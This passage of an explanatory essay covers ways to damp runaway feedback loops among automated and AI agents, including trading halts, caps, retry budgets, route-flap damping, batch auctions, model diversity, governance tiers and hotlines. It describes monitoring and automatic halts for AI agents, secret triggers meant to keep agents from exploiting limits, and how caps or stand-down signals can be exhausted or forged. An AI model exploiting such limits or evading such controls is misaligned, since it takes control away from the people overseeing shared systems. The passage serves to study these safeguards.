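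The United States introduced similar pauses after the flash crash of 2010. If a share's price moves outside a band around its average over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way, trading in it stops for five minutes. In its *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the LULD Plan, which runs the scheme, saw no need to change the bands, though its members were discussing how to extend them to overnight trading. But Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) describe circuit breakers in general as "ill-understood and understudied" in *Circuit breakers and market runs*.

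### Making each reaction smaller

A cap on reactions lowers the loop gain without stopping the system, but its effect depends on what it limits. The sixty funds that each sell 2 units of a share for every 1% fall have a gain of 1.2. If no fund may sell more than 3 units per round, an initial fall of 1% leads to further falls of 1.2%, 1.44% and 1.73%. From the fourth round on, every fund sells its maximum of 3 units, and the price falls by 1.8% each time. This cap stops the falls from growing but doesn't end them. A cap of 10 units per fund for the whole day would end the selling after the price had fallen by 6% beyond the initial 1%.

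Reid and colleagues suggest limiting both how often an AI agent may act and how much it may consume in total, though they admit that the thresholds are difficult to choose. If the carrier's defence may send only 50 probes, the shop's monthly stock count can no longer set off thousands, but an attacker who knows the limit can use it up first.

A cap also fails if the loop can raise it. The selling program in the flash crash was limited to 9% of recent trading volume, so it could sell faster as volume rose. A limit set at a fixed number of contracts per minute would not have increased with volume.

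Sanity checks block outputs that look wrong, such as a price outside a normal range. A check that rejected daily rises above 30% would not have stopped the fly book's price, which rose 27% a day, but a $1,000 limit would have stopped it long before it reached $1 million. Reid and colleagues also suggest using a second language model as a checker, but warn that it may make the same errors as the agents it checks. In systems that learn, more exploration can also weaken reactions, but it leads to worse choices.

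### Adding slack

Computer networks have relied on randomised waiting times since the 1970s. On early Ethernet networks, two machines that transmitted at the same moment garbled each other's messages. Each then picked one of two waiting times at random before trying again, because they would have kept colliding if both had waited the same fixed time. This left a 50% chance of another collision. After a second collision, each picked from four waiting times, which lowered the chance to 25%.

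Random waiting spreads retries out but doesn't reduce their number. A retry budget does, by limiting retries to a fixed share of a program's requests. The simulated server described earlier can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones. With a budget of 10%, retries add at most 3, so the server always has room for 2 more and any backlog clears. However, some requests will fail that would have succeeded with another attempt. An owner who ignores the budget also gets more requests answered during an overload, which leaves less capacity for everyone else.

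Slack can backfire, as internet routing shows. Routers exchange information about which networks they can reach, and a link that keeps failing and recovering makes thousands of them update their records. In the 1990s engineers introduced route-flap damping, in which a router temporarily stops using an unstable route. Suppose a router adds 1,000 penalty points for each change, stops using the route above 2,000 points, and starts using it again below 750. If the points halve every 15 minutes, three quick changes make the route unusable for half an hour.

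In 2002 the computer scientist Zhuoqing Morley Mao and three colleagues showed that damping could block a route for up to an hour, even if it had failed only once and had already recovered. When a route disappears, routers try one alternative path after another and announce each attempt. A router several steps away sees a burst of changes and treats the route as unstable, although all the changes result from a single failure. European network operators advised against damping in 2006. In 2013 they recommended it again with a much higher threshold, 6,000 points, which the three changes in the example would not reach.

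In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, which would add slack to financial markets by removing the reward for tiny advantages in speed. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and match them all at one price. A trader who is five millionths of a second faster than others would benefit only if news arrived in the last five millionths of a second of the interval, a chance of 1 in 20,000. Traders would have to compete on price instead. Kasahara and Yamada also cite a 1992 model by Ananth Madhavan in which periodic auctions keep working when continuous trading breaks down.

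Auctions of this kind would not stop a loop in which each price change triggers the next. If each fall in price led to one 1.2 times as large in the next auction, then with ten auctions a second, the falls would be about six times as large after one second. Longer intervals between auctions would give people time to step in.

Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an AI agent's decision and its transaction for the same reason. But delays also slow helpful reactions. If the program that removed surplus servers acted two steps late, it would cause the same growing swings as if its figures were two steps old. In a falling market, a delay that holds back sellers may also hold back the buyers who would have steadied the price.

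### Making the systems less alike

Reid and colleagues recommend checking which agents share a model, training data or instructions, and then varying them. How much this helps depends on where the shared errors come from. Suppose 60% of the variance in each system's error comes from its model and 40% from the news service it reads.

| A thousand systems with | Variance of their average error |
|---|---|
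| The same model and the same news service | 1 |
| Independent models and the same news service | 0.4006 |
| Independent models and independent news services | 0.001 |

Buying models from many suppliers can remove only the correlation that comes from the models themselves. When hackers posted the false report of explosions at the White House, it was a signal to sell for any system that relied on the Associated Press, whoever had built it. Varying the sources would help more in such a case, but many sources repeat one another. The first improvement in the table may also be unachievable, since capable models tend to resemble one another even when different companies make them.

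Variety among the systems makes a joint shock smaller, but, as with the walkers on the Millennium Bridge, it lowers the loop gain only if it weakens the average reaction. Reid and colleagues do not report how much varying the models reduces failures in practice.

### Who can apply these remedies?

Most of these measures need someone with the authority to impose them. Reid and colleagues divide AI agents into three tiers by how much governance they share. The examples in the table come from outside their framework.

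| Tier | Example | Who can stop a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every system | The programs inside AWS | That organisation |
| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | Traders on a stock exchange | Whoever runs the shared platform |
| Open: no common authority | Agents that meet on the public internet | Each owner, for its own systems only |

An owner can misjudge which tier its system belongs to. For example, a company may think it controls every agent in its customer service, but a customer can send their own agent to ask for a refund. The system then includes an agent the company can't inspect or switch off.

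In the federated tier, the operator can require limits that no member would adopt alone. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation whose agents hold back from a shared resource leaves more for its competitors. For agents that overuse such a resource, they propose automatic limits with secret triggers, so that the agents can't exploit them. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, because traders would not know when to rush their trades. But traders who knew that a halt could come at any price might start selling earlier, and the framework includes no evidence for either effect.

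In the open tier, a loop may run through several platforms, and no single operator can halt it. The operators have no forum in which to agree on a joint halt, and it is unclear whether the law would protect a joint halt that interrupted everybody's business. No one yet has the infrastructure to monitor the whole population of agents.

Reid and colleagues present all their controls as options. For agents that destabilise a shared environment, they list mandatory delays and monitoring with automatic halts, but they report no trial of either with AI agents. Studies of halts on financial exchanges have had mixed results, as described above. Some smaller measures have more direct support. For example, Reid and colleagues draw on a study of language models by Zhu and colleagues to suggest adding an agent that argues the opposite case when agents drift towards a majority view.

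### Rivals without a referee

Two rival states have no platform operator above them, but they can talk to each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the first "hotline". If one state's defence attacks by mistake, that state can use such a link to say so before the other retaliates. The carrier and the shop could do the same with a telephone number that someone answers at night, if that person has the authority to switch off the defence.

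A hotline works at human speed, so it can't prevent the first thousand moves of an exchange between machines. It can stop people from restarting or widening the exchange. Rivals could also agree on an electronic signal that makes both sides' defences stand down, but an attacker who forged the signal would disarm them both.

Either side can also refuse to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.
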